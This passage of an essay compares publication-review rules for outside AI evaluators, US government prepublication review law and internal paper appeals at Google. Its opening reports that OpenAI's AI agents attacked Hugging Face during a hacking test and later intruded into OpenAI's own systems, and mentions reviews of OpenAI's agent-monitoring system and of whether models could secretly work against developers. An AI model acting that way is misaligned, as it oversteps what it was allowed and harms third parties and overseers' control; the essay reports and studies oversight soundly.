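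### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spend six days on its premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe the terms in unusual detail:

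- OpenAI set the dates they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded earlier incidents in training and a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.
- The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for. They left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and what it planned to fix.
- The investigators could always describe the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information.
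- They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the records.

OpenAI and the investigators tried to agree on wording to describe each cut. If they couldn't, a statement at the front of the report would at least tell readers that something important was missing. According to the published statement, OpenAI made no cuts important to the conclusions except those noted in the text. One of these was to the description of how the main model was trained and used. OpenAI also allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased other passages.

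The statement is useful because it warns readers about a disputed cut without revealing what was cut. But it covers only redactions. Wijk and colleagues also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. Many of these edits may have been improvements, since OpenAI's staff knew the systems better, but readers can't compare the drafts. OpenAI published its own report on the attack without showing it to the investigators first.

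To their credit, the investigators also disclosed a pressure that no contract can remove. They knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident, and this influenced some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They still stood by their conclusions. Other evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill presumably feel the same pressure.

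During the same summer, METR and Redwood accepted stricter terms for a separate review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. They said they expected more transparency in future. OpenAI seems to have had no fixed policy, since it gave the same two organisations quite different terms within a few weeks.

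### Whether embedded evaluators can publish without consent

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said these evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence".

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations, who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications. The companies were worried that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. Three days later, Anthropic had reportedly softened its position towards some evaluators. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI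 said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

Later that month, Anthropic gave six METR researchers roughly the same access as its own risk staff and waived its right to block their publications. It can still ask METR to remove some material, including customer data, privileged communications with lawyers, and details of model architecture, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. METR can describe the type of material removed and dispute the reason publicly.

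METR is so far the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic has two lower tiers of evaluators. Those in the middle tier can also publish without its approval, but those in the lowest tier, who do narrow reviews, still need permission. The lowest tier includes SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. Requiring permission for narrow reviews is odd because they reveal fewer secrets, although a biological finding may need a hazard check.

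It isn't clear which terms apply to Faculty, the part of the consulting firm Accenture that Anthropic chose as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for Faculty's work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Even if Faculty has the right to publish, it could hesitate to upset a client. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR, by contrast, relies on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, apart from free use of their models.

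At OpenAI, Apollo Research has agreed to publish two reports on whether models could secretly work against their developers. Zvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be redacted, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

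Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The rule protects OpenAI from an employee who misremembers, but Apollo may have to show OpenAI what an employee said, and employees who know this may say less. Zvi welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of Sam Altman's promise to match Anthropic's employee-level access.

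Some embedded evaluators can publish without the lab's approval of their conclusions, but none of the terms made public lets them publish everything they see. The table compares those terms with earlier ones.

| Evaluation | What the company could cut or block | What the evaluator could tell readers about cuts |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5, August 2025 | OpenAI had to approve the text | METR disclosed the approval, and a staff member later listed the cuts |
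| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI had to approve the text and could block conclusions based on non-public information | METR disclosed the terms and the effect of the review |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring, July–August 2026 | Everything beyond a broad summary, and sensitive information within it | They couldn't independently disclose redactions |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Agreed descriptions of cuts, and a statement about any other important ones |
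| METR inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Narrow categories, such as customer data | The type of material cut, and whether METR thinks the cut justified |
| Apollo inside OpenAI, from November 2026 | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | How the cuts affect its conclusions |

The terms have generally improved for evaluators, but the companies offered them voluntarily and could offer worse ones next time. Starting in 2028, an Illinois law will limit that freedom. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), it will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. The auditing organisation run by Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI partly because of its limits on publishing, endorsed the bill.

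### Checking a report without controlling it

A company has good reason to read a report before publication. Evaluators make mistakes about systems they have known for only a few days, and they may accidentally reveal a secret. METR itself considers it very reasonable for developers to check for that. Without such a check, companies would probably share much less, and the reports would have less depth, even if evaluators could write them more freely.

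If companies can get evaluators' reports rewritten, readers can't tell an honest favourable report from one that the company improved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 models have a serious problem, and that evaluators find it in 16 of them and never raise a false alarm. They write 84 favourable reports, of which four, or about 5%, are wrong. If companies get half of the 16 unfavourable reports rewritten as favourable, 12 of the 92 favourable reports, or about 13%, are wrong.

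If companies can block reports but not rewrite them, the favourable ones stay as reliable as before, but eight unfavourable ones are never published. A right to block would do far less harm if evaluators announced each evaluation when it began, as Google's Project Zero does with software flaws, because the public would notice when a report was missing.

Evaluators can also publish what they wrote before the company responded. In May 2026, METR (2026) released two versions of its review of a section of Anthropic's February risk report. One covered the section as METR first received it, and the other anticipated Anthropic's changes. METR listed the differences and recommended the original version. Even the updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concludes that the section doesn't adequately support its claim of very low risk. Anthropic had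 shared non-public material for the review, so evaluators with privileged access don't always reach favorable conclusions. But readers can't tell from published criticism how much other criticism a company blocked.

It seems fairest to give the company a short, fixed period to propose factual corrections and request cuts on listed grounds. The evaluator should decide which corrections to accept and be free to disclose every cut. If they disagree about whether something is confidential, a third person who has seen the passage should decide, because a company that decides alone can call almost any embarrassing detail confidential.

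### A university co-author on the protein-design paper

Suppose a university biochemist co-wrote the protein-design paper. Her university's contract gives the invented lab 30 days to read the manuscript and at most 60 more to file a patent. The lab can also remove its own secrets, so the three training settings stay out for the six months the head of research allowed. It has no power over the product result. If the head of research had given in to the communications department, the biochemist could have insisted on the original sentence.

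The connecting part of the appendix needs a separate rule, because the ordinary clause would let the biochemist publish it on day 91. The contract lets either side send a passage to a named outside panel, but only on hazard grounds, and both must accept the panel's decision. The university's lawyers agree only after some persuasion, because even a narrow power to forbid publication might affect the export-control exemption. The biochemist reads the passage and agrees that only vetted researchers should have it, so neither side uses the panel.

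## How governments review employees' writings and how authors appeal

AI companies publish little about how they decide which papers to release, so an employee who disputes a decision has less to go on than a university, which can consult its contract with the company. The United States government has faced a similar problem for more than fifty years, and its rules and the court opinions about them are public. Under its system of prepublication review, people who have had access to government secrets must show certain writings to their agency before publishing them, even decades after they leave.

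Most authors in the famous disputes were former intelligence officers writing books and articles, not scientists reporting results. But they had the same complaints as researchers at AI companies, such as slow reviewers and cuts that seemed to protect someone's reputation.

### The agreement

The obligation begins when an employee gets access to secrets. In *Edgar v. Haines*, Judge Niemeyer (2021) describes two forms that employees sign, both binding for life. On the general form, they promise never to give classified information to anyone not authorised to receive it. A stricter form covers information derived from intelligence sources and methods, and employees who sign it must submit for review any writing, including fiction, that might draw on such information.

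"Classified" has a fairly precise meaning. A presidential order lists the subjects that officials may classify, such as weapons systems and intelligence activities, and sets three levels. Information is Confidential if officials can reasonably expect its release to damage national security, Secret if they can expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they can expect exceptionally grave damage.

### Submission and review

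Each agency has its own rule about what authors must submit. The table shows four agencies' rules as of 2021, when Niemeyer ruled on them.

| Agency | What authors must submit | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | Anything that mentions the CIA, or intelligence on a subject where the author had access to secrets | 30 days as a general rule, longer for long or complex texts |
| Defense Department | Official information on military matters, national security or other subjects of significant concern to the department | Authors should submit articles at least 10 working days before publication, and books at least 30 |
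| National Security Agency (NSA) | Anything the author isn't sure is unclassified and approved for release | A goal of 25 days |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies | Anything that discusses the office, the intelligence agencies or national security | 30 days, "as priorities and resources allow" |

The text then goes to a review office, which is the Prepublication Classification Review Board at the CIA and the Defense Office of Prepublication and Security Review at the Defense Department. The CIA's reviewers look only for classified information. The Defense Department's reviewers also look for technical data under export controls, and for harmless-looking details that could together reveal something sensitive. ODNI's policy is the broadest, and aims in part to keep publication from harming ODNI's own mission. A reviewer could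 stretch that aim to cover embarrassing material much more easily than she could stretch the CIA's rule.

Any of the four agencies can send a text to another agency that has an interest in it. For example, the CIA referred a manuscript by Melvin Goodman, a former CIA employee, to the Defense Department, according to the complaint in *Edgar et al v. Coats et al* (2019). Timothy Edgar, who had worked at ODNI, wrote a book on surveillance that went to both the CIA and the NSA. He tried several times to contact the reviewers there but never reached them, according to the trial court in *Edgar v. Coats*.

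When reviewers do talk with an author, they go through the disputed passages together. The author may offer vaguer wording or point to a public source for the information. Judge Wald explained in *McGehee v. Casey* (1983) that the author has to find that source because the agency can't search everything ever published. A lawyer named McClanahan told Federal News Network that authors can make the review easier by leaving real names out of the main text and keeping careful footnotes.

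An author who still disagrees can appeal inside the agency. Richard Immerman, a historian who had worked at ODNI for about two years, appealed in 2013 after ODNI and the CIA demanded cuts to his history of the CIA. By his account, both agencies gave way on many passages and he eventually published roughly 80% of the text they had first removed, which would mean the first review was very poor.

Edgar also thought that some of the cuts to his manuscript were unjustified, but he didn't challenge them because he wanted to avoid a delay and stay on good terms with the reviewers. An appeal process helps less when authors are reluctant to use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that appeals restore 80% of the text in dispute but only one in four authors who object to cuts appeals. If those authors all lost similar amounts of text, appeals restore only 20% of what they objected to losing.

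### Caseload and delay

These rules cover millions of people, counting military personnel, according to *Edgar v. Haines*, a page by the Knight Institute, one of the groups that challenged the system in court. The CIA's board reviewed a few dozen manuscripts a year in the late 1970s and thousands of submissions a year by the mid-2010s, though many of the later ones were short items such as résumés.

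Court records show how long some authors waited for a first decision:

| Author | Work | Main agency | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ralph McGehee, 1981 | Magazine article | CIA | 4 days |
| Timothy Edgar, 2016–17 | Book | ODNI | 3 months |
| Richard Immerman, 2013 | Book | ODNI | 6 months |
| Mark Fallon, 2017 | Book | Defense Department | 7 months |
| Melvin Goodman | Latest of nine books | CIA | 11 months |

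All five of these authors sued, so their waits were probably longer than average. Goodman said that reviews of his other books typically took less than two months. His experience suggests that the CIA can come close to its 30-day target for a book, but not reliably.

### What the agreement can forbid

The courts first had to decide whether the government could enforce such an agreement, since the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech. Victor Marchetti had worked at the CIA for 14 years, including as an assistant to its deputy director. After resigning in 1969, he published a novel about a fictional spy agency, criticised the CIA in a magazine, and sent an article about his experiences to *Esquire* and six other publishers. The government said this article contained secrets, and sued.

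In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), Judge Haynsworth ruled that the agreement was valid, mainly because Marchetti had signed it to get a job that gave him access to secrets. But he held that Marchetti could still criticise the CIA like anyone else, and that the agency could block only information that was classified and not already public. Rumours did not count as public, because a former official who confirms a rumour tells people something new.

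Haynsworth also thought the CIA should answer within 30 days "in all events", since a long delay could do as much damage as a refusal. The CIA's later rule allows more time for complex texts.

If the CIA refused, Marchetti could ask a court to review the decision, but he would have to bring the case himself. That lets an agency win by doing nothing, even over passages it probably wouldn't care enough about to go to court.

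### The penalty for skipping review

Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the agency's work in South Vietnam without submitting it for review. The government sued him but conceded, for the purposes of the lawsuit, that the book contained no classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), a majority of the Supreme Court still ruled against him, holding that he had breached his trust by denying the CIA the chance to check the book first. The Court imposed a "constructive trust", which required Snepp to give the government everything he earned from the book. He had already received about $60,000 in advances.

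The majority relied on testimony from the CIA's director, Stansfield Turner. He said some sources had stopped working with the agency and foreign intelligence services had complained because of Snepp's book and others like it. The majority also thought ordinary damages would not work, because the government might have to reveal more secrets in court to prove the harm.

Three justices dissented. Justice Stevens argued that the agreement existed to protect secrets, and that Snepp had revealed none. He also suggested that the foreign services might have been worried about real leaks in other books. The majority replied that nothing in the record supported that suggestion. Still, Turner's testimony did not separate the effect of Snepp's book from the effect of the others, so it is rather weak evidence that Snepp's book did harm.

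After *Snepp*, an author who skips review can lose all her earnings from the text even if the reviewers would have cut nothing. That gives authors a strong reason to submit work when they are unsure whether the rules cover it, which presumably adds to the reviewers' workload.

### How closely judges check the reasons

An author who sues over a cut wants a judge to decide whether the passage is dangerous, but Haynsworth thought judges shouldn't try. He reasoned that a detail that looks trivial to an outsider may be important to someone who knows how it fits with other secrets, so he would have let courts ask only whether the information was classified and whether it was already public. Judge Craven agreed with the rest of the ruling, but he rejected a flat rule that judges could never question officials, even though he would give them the benefit of nearly every doubt.

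The courts moved partly towards Craven's view. In the follow-up case, *Alfred A. Knopf, Inc. v. Colby*, Haynsworth allowed judges to ask whether a passage met the official criteria for classification, but with a presumption that officials had done their job properly.

*McGehee* went further by requiring judges to review the CIA's classification decisions afresh. Ralph McGehee, a former CIA officer, wrote an article accusing the agency of spreading false information about El Salvador. The CIA marked parts of it Secret, and he published the rest and sued. Wald held that a judge can defer to the CIA only if its explanation is reasoned and detailed, and shows a logical connection between each deletion and the reason for it. She reasoned that McGehee deserved a closer review than someone who requests government files, because he already had the information and the CIA was trying to silence him.

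McGehee still lost, because the judges found the CIA's secret explanations convincing. Judges' acceptance of such explanations has been the usual difficulty for authors. In a different kind of case, over access to government records, a government lawyer told Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, that courts should defer to any logical and plausible explanation. Kavanaugh asked, "Isn't that going to cover 100 percent of the cases?" According to FAS's *When Can a Court Reject an Agency Classification Claim?*, the lawyer answered that the government would never submit an explanation that wasn't logical or plausible.

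If judges behave that way, suing rarely changes the outcome. The right to sue may still improve the first decision, because a reviewer who might have to justify each cut to a judge will probably avoid cuts she can't explain.

Information can also remain classified after it has been published. Valerie Plame Wilson, a former CIA officer, wanted to give the dates of her early service in a memoir. The dates were already in the *Congressional Record*, because she had let a member of Congress print a letter from the CIA that contained them. The Second Circuit (2009), a federal appeals court, ruled that the dates were still classified because the CIA itself had not released them to the public.

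### Whether the author's lawyer may read the text

Danny Stillman worked at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. According to the trial court in *Stillman v. Central Intelligence Agency*, he made nine trips to China in the 1990s, where he visited weapons facilities and talked with Chinese scientists. He then wrote a book about China's nuclear programme. In October 2000 the government told him that the book contained classified information and refused him permission to publish it.

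Stillman sued, but the government would not let his lawyer, Mark Zaid, read the disputed passages. A trial judge ruled in June 2002 that Zaid could see the manuscript if he passed a background check, as reported in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Courts can review CIA classification decisions, allow review by attorneys* (2002). The government ran the check and found Zaid trustworthy, but still appealed. Its lawyer told the appeals court there was a "significant risk" of accidental disclosure, according to Reuters' *U.S. Pursues Bid to Censor Book on China's Nuclear Program* (2002).

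In *Stillman v. Central Intelligence Agency*, Chief Judge Ginsburg (2003) reversed the ruling without deciding whether an author has a right to such help. He told the trial judge to read the manuscript and both sides' statements first, and to try to decide without help from Zaid, the author's lawyer. The judge should weigh the need for Zaid's help against the risk to national security only if that proved impossible.

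This is a sensible way to avoid an unnecessary constitutional ruling, but it is hard on authors. Stillman could at least describe himself as an expert in classification. An author without that expertise would have to answer the government's secret arguments alone and without seeing them.

In March 2007, almost six and a half years after the first refusal, the trial court ruled that the CIA could block 23 sections of the manuscript (Aftergood, 2007, *CIA Blocks Book on Chinese Nuclear Weapons*). Stillman's lawyer had estimated that the government cleared about 85% of the manuscript during the dispute.

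### The challenge to the whole system

In 2019 Edgar, Immerman, Goodman, Fallon and Anuradha Bhagwati, a former Marine officer, sued four agencies. They argued that the whole review system was unconstitutional because its rules were vague and too broad, gave officials too much discretion and set no firm deadlines. They did not ask the court to restore any particular passage.

The appeals court accepted that the rules could discourage people from writing. Edgar said he had given up some pieces, and Fallon had turned down offers to write articles. That was enough to let them sue, but they lost on everything else. Niemeyer wrote that they had signed the agreements voluntarily, and that the system only had to be a reasonable way to protect secrets. He compared the system to a funnel, in which agencies review a great deal of writing because a secret could be anywhere, but remove only a little.

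The funnel is a good argument for asking authors to submit a lot, but a weaker one for making them wait, because a book that comes back uncut after seven months has still been delayed.

In May 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Authors can still sue over particular cuts, as McClanahan pointed out, but they will find it very hard to challenge the system itself.

### John Bolton's book

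The dispute over John Bolton's memoir shows what can happen when someone senior overrules a reviewer. Bolton was Donald Trump's national security adviser until September 2019, and his book was highly critical of Trump. At the end of December, he submitted it to the National Security Council, the White House body he had just left.

Ellen Knight, a career official who ran the council's prepublication review, worked through the manuscript with Bolton for nearly four months, and he made many changes at her request. By 27 April 2020 she had concluded that it no longer contained classified information, but he never received a letter confirming this.

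In early May the council began a second review without telling Bolton. Michael Ellis, a political appointee, carried it out at the request of Bolton's successor and decided that the book still contained classified information. Bolton had grown tired of waiting and told his publisher to go ahead. In June the government sued to stop publication and to take his earnings, as it had taken Snepp's.

Judge Royce Lamberth refused to stop the book because the publisher had already shipped more than 200,000 copies. But he thought Bolton had probably revealed secrets and broken his agreement by not waiting for written approval. In September, Knight's lawyer told the court that political appointees had interfered with her review and that Ellis had no experience with this kind of work. The Justice Department dropped the lawsuit in June 2021, after Trump left office, and Bolton kept his earnings from the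 book. In October 2025 a grand jury indicted him over diary-like notes he allegedly shared with relatives, but that case is not about the book's review.

Ellis may have been right about some passages. He outranked Knight and could have known about secrets that she didn't. But he worked for the president the book criticised, he started after Knight, the expert, had finished, and he had no deadline. Even an honest second review would have looked like an attempt to delay the book until after the election.

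Few authors have an enemy as powerful as Bolton's, but the weakness in the procedure was a common one. Nobody had to put Knight's approval in writing, so her superiors could treat the review as unfinished for as long as they liked.

### The critics and the agencies

Critics say reviewers cut too much because, like company lawyers, they risk trouble only when they let something through. "There's no disincentive to over redact," McClanahan told Federal News Network.

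Several authors also say the reviewers protected the agencies' reputations. Goodman believes all the CIA's changes to his latest book did this. Fallon, who wrote about the government's treatment of prisoners, said some passages cut from his book had already appeared in unclassified congressional reports. The ACLU, a civil liberties group that helped bring the lawsuit, reports on its *Edgar v. Haines* page that all the cuts to Immerman's writing concerned publicly sourced material, some of which the CIA had published itself.

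The presidential order in force when McGehee wrote forbade officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, and the current order has a similar rule. If the authors are right, the reviewers broke this rule, but an outsider can't check because the evidence is in the deleted passages. Immerman's claim is the most believable because the agencies backed down when he appealed.

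The agencies' best reply is that an author can't always tell which details are sensitive. She may mention a date or a place that means nothing to her but would help a foreign government identify a source. The Supreme Court accepted this argument in Snepp's case. It also accepted that a book containing no secrets can do damage if its author ignored the review rules, because sources need to believe the CIA can keep secrets. These points justify a check by the agency, but they don't justify making it slow or letting the agency ignore a public source that the author has shown it.

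A reviewer asks whether a passage would damage national security, and a judge asks whether the reviewer's answer is plausible. Through no fault of the agencies, neither considers whether the public needs the information anyway. In a separate statement in *McGehee*, Wald wrote that judges had no authority to weigh this, but that some part of the government ought to. News organisations later made a related argument on behalf of publishers, telling the Supreme Court that the system suppresses information of "profound public interest", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Edgar v. Ratcliffe*. This gap in review hardly matters for a seriously dangerous technical detail, which few readers need, but it matters much more when an agency wants to hide its own misconduct.

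### What a company can copy

A company could adopt several parts of this system without any change in the law.

An AI company could start with written rules that authors can read. The CIA's rule is useful because it requires authors to submit a lot but lets reviewers remove only classified information. Google's list of sensitive topics specified what authors had to submit but did little to limit what reviewers could change. The company could also copy the ban on using secrecy to prevent embarrassment.

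An AI lab could set deadlines for review, but it should also decide what happens when a reviewer misses one. Most of the agencies' targets are not binding, and authors have waited many times longer without any remedy. Under the invented lab's rule, a late paper goes to the next level, so Goodman's book would have moved past the first reviewer within a week.

The most valuable practice for AI labs to borrow may be giving a reason for each cut. Under *McGehee*, the government must connect each deletion to a specific harm. An author who learns that reviewers object to paragraph 12 because it reveals an unpublished method can show that someone has already published it. Having to justify each cut will also make reviewers think harder about whether it is needed.

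Finally, a company could let a second person reconsider a refusal. Immerman's case suggests that this can reverse many bad decisions, but Bolton's shows that a second review can also overturn a good one. Appeals protect authors, and letting a superior reopen an approved paper weakens their protection, so the superior should need a stronger reason than an author who appeals and have less time to act.

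### What does not carry over

Judges insisted on prompt review and specific reasons because the First Amendment limits how the government can restrict speech. It doesn't restrain private employers, so an author at a company can't use those rulings to challenge her employer, and usually no judge will ask whether the company's reasons make sense. Whistleblower laws protect some disclosures, but they don't give her a general right to publish. A company that promises a deadline or a second reader can normally withdraw the promise.

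The penalties may not carry over to companies either. In *Snepp*, the dissenters compared the agreement to a private employee's promise not to compete with his employer, which courts enforce only within limits. The majority answered that such private law had no bearing on a contract the CIA had made to protect intelligence sources. A company therefore may not be able to take a former researcher's royalties merely because she skipped its review, although it could still sue her for revealing real secrets.

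Companies also have no equivalent of classification. Trade secret law concerns commercial value, so it doesn't help decide whether a protein model is dangerous. A company can define its own hazard levels, similar to the government's classification levels. But the people who apply the definitions could also rewrite them, and no outside court would hold them to the old version.

Most of these authors had also left the government by the time they argued with it. Edgar worried about staying on good terms with the reviewers even after he had left. A researcher who still works at an AI company has more to lose, because the people she argues with may influence her salary and her next project. Companies should therefore expect fewer appeals than the government gets, even if their first decisions are no better.

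The invented lab follows the government's method for the protein paper. In its letter to the author, the lab lists the three training settings and the connecting part of the appendix as separate items, rather than calling the paper "too sensitive". It gives a reason for each item and the name of someone to reply to. If the author finds a public source for one of the settings, she can send it to the head of research, who has five working days to restore the setting or explain in writing why the source isn't enough. The lab also approves the rest of the paper in writing, so nobody can later claim that the review never ended.

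## Appealing a blocked paper inside the company

The protein paper's author now has a letter that gives a reason for every cut. If she thinks a reason is wrong, she needs someone to hear her argument, preferably someone who didn't make the decision. AI companies say little in public about whether an author can get such a hearing. Neither Google DeepMind's account of its reviews nor the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic give her a right of appeal, though a lab may have more generous unpublished rules.

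Two disputes at Google produced enough emails and court papers to show what authors there could do in practice.

### Timnit Gebru's paper on language models

In November 2020, Google told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. She and Jeff Dean, who led Google's research, each described the dispute in an email to colleagues. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints both emails.

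Gebru wrote that a meeting appeared on her calendar about two and a half hours before it began. At the meeting, her manager's manager told her that "it has been decided" and gave her until the following week to withdraw the paper. She asked who had objected, what exactly was wrong and whether she could change it. She eventually learned that her manager could read her a confidential document of feedback, but that she wasn't supposed to know who had written it or what process they had followed.

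Dean wrote that the authors had shared the paper only a day before the conference deadline and submitted it without waiting for feedback. A team from several departments then found that it ignored relevant research. It discussed bias and the environmental impact of large models but left out recent attempts to reduce bias and later work on making the models more efficient. He said the authors had received feedback explaining this.

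The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a manager can read out real criticisms and still refuse to say who made them. But the faults Dean listed were easy to fix, since authors can usually add references before a conference publishes the final version. Neither email mentions an offer to let Gebru do so. Withdrawal was a harsh response to missing references, so she had some reason to suspect that Google had another objection.

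Gebru twice asked Google to reconsider, though she had no written reasons to respond to. She first wrote a detailed reply to the feedback she could find, which she says managers ignored. She then wrote to Megan Kacholia, a vice-president, and offered to take her own name off the paper if Google explained who had reviewed it and how, and made future reviews more transparent. Otherwise, she said, she would leave at a later date. According to Dean, he and Kacholia had made the decision themselves, so Gebru was appealing to the people who had refused her.

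Her demand to know every reviewer's name is harder to judge. Reviewers may be franker if the author doesn't know who they are, which is why many journals keep them anonymous. But an author needs to know whether an objection came from a scientist or from someone whose product the paper criticises. A company could meet both needs by telling her each reviewer's department and role, and having someone else check the names for conflicts of interest.

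Google and Gebru still disagree about how her employment ended. Dean told staff that Google accepted "her decision to resign", while Gebru said Google had fired her. According to MIT Technology Review (2020), she had asked to negotiate a last date after her holiday, but Google cut off her email before she returned.

Google finished an internal investigation of the affair in February 2021, and Dean announced a plan to clarify how papers get approved, NDTV reports. He also acknowledged that Google should have handled it better, according to Fortune (2021). On the same day, Google confirmed that it had dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who led the ethics team with Gebru, and accused her of taking confidential documents. Clearer rules for the first review were useful, but they don't help an author whose paper has already been refused at that stage.

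### Satrajit Chatterjee's paper on chip design

Chatterjee's dispute began with a Google project that used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, to arrange the parts of a computer chip. Dean co-wrote a paper on the project that appeared in *Nature* in June 2021. Chatterjee, a senior engineering manager, had to assess whether the method was good enough to sell. Most of what follows comes from his *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023). He swore that it was true to the best of his knowledge and belief, but it is still one side's account.

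His team found that older methods often did as well or better. He came to believe that Google was misleading its shareholders and a company it was discussing a $120 million cloud deal with. In April 2021, Google gave him a written warning for making "uncredible claims of fraud and academic misconduct" in an unprofessional tone. The warning lowered his performance rating and ruled out a promotion that year.

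He then wrote a paper with colleagues and outside scientists. They reported that an established academic program produced chip wiring 26% shorter than Google's method did, with about 100,000 times less computation. They asked for permission to publish around 1 November 2021.

Jay Yagnik, a vice-president, set up a "resolution committee" to deal with the paper. Yagnik and the committee's chairman, Jon Orwant, both worked under Dean. Chatterjee complained that a committee of Dean's subordinates couldn't independently judge a paper that disputed Dean's work, but Yagnik refused to set up another. In February 2022, Chatterjee met the committee and argued with it by email. On 23 March, almost five months after the request, the committee refused to let him publish.

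The complaint doesn't give the committee's reasons. One of Chatterjee's emails objects to holding the paper back "before further experiments are conducted", so the committee apparently thought the evidence was incomplete. That judgement may have been scientifically sound, even if the committee had a conflict of interest. But Chatterjee had no way to appeal it to someone who didn't work for Dean.

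He said he would take the matter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and the board of its parent company. Google dismissed him that month. By his account, Google's reason was that he had made baseless accusations of fraud.

Chatterjee sued for wrongful dismissal and retaliation. In July 2023 a California judge tentatively refused to throw out his claims, according to The Star's *Fired Google AI engineer’s whistleblower lawsuit moves ahead* (2023). The judge found that he had adequately supported his retaliation claim, which let the lawsuit continue but didn't establish that Google had broken the law or that the *Nature* paper was wrong. It isn't clear how the case ended.

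Chatterjee got more of a hearing than Gebru, because a committee met him and discussed his paper for weeks. But Google appears to have created the committee for his case, and its members' careers depended on one of the authors he was criticising. Orwant also told him that the committee wouldn't examine his misconduct claim against the *Nature* authors, and sent him to Employee Relations, the department that had handled the complaints against him. Chatterjee believes that nobody ever investigated his claim.

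### Rules for an appeal

Both refusals seem to have rested, at least officially, on the quality of the paper. A lab that lets authors appeal only against hazard and commercial grounds would therefore have helped neither of them. The invented lab covers all three:

| Ground for refusal | Who hears the appeal | What it takes to reverse the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | A senior scientist whom the board appoints, and who runs no product and doesn't report to the head of research | The scientist's decision |
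| Hazard | Three specialists who took no part in the first decision | All three must agree |
| Quality | Outside peer reviewers | A journal or conference accepts the paper |

Peer reviewers are well suited to judge a paper's quality, and if the company's only concern is that the paper is weak, it loses little if a conference rejects it. The authors must wait for acceptance before posting a preprint, since otherwise a weak paper would still become public under the company's name.

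Any author may appeal, including a visitor or the most junior person on the team, though their co-authors may be afraid to. Chatterjee's complaint describes a colleague, Amir Yazdanbakhsh, who took his name off an earlier report at his manager's request. When Yazdanbakhsh asked Chatterjee to put it back, he wrote that he feared retaliation from the managers above him, because his own manager was an author of the *Nature* paper.

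An author can appeal if the decision contains a factual error, she has new evidence, a decision-maker had a conflict of interest, or a milder remedy would be enough. She has 15 working days to appeal and gets an answer within 15 more. She can appeal only once unless she finds something new.

A researcher who appeals sees the whole record of a commercial objection. For a hazard objection, she may get only a general explanation, so she can choose one of the three specialists, who reads the full reasons and can challenge them. Danny Stillman had less help when an appeals court told the trial judge to try to rule without assistance from Stillman's lawyer.

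The disputed part stays unpublished during the appeal, but the rest of the paper can appear. If a conference is already reviewing the paper in confidence, the authors leave the whole paper under review unless the objection is that it is hazardous. They can still withdraw it before publication, but they can't get their place at the conference back once they give it up. Under this rule, Gebru wouldn't have had to withdraw her paper within a week.

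Under these rules, the head of research no longer has the final say on a commercial restriction if the author appeals. Nobody could previously overrule the biosecurity reviewer on the appendix, but three specialists now can if they all disagree with her. The lab accepts this because neither an executive nor a product team can use the appeal to put pressure on her. The people who hear an appeal can loosen a restriction but can't tighten it, so an author doesn't risk a stricter one by appealing.

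### A fresh look or a check of procedure

Whoever hears an appeal can either read the paper and judge afresh whether the lab should publish it, or check only the procedure behind the first decision. A procedural check covers whether the right people read the paper, whether any of them had a conflict of interest, and whether they gave reasons on time.

Checking the procedure is quick and takes no knowledge of biology, and nobody new has to read the dangerous passage. It would have caught the problem with the reporting lines in Chatterjee's case. But a company that fails such a check can appoint different people, follow every step and refuse the paper again, even if the refusal is wrong.

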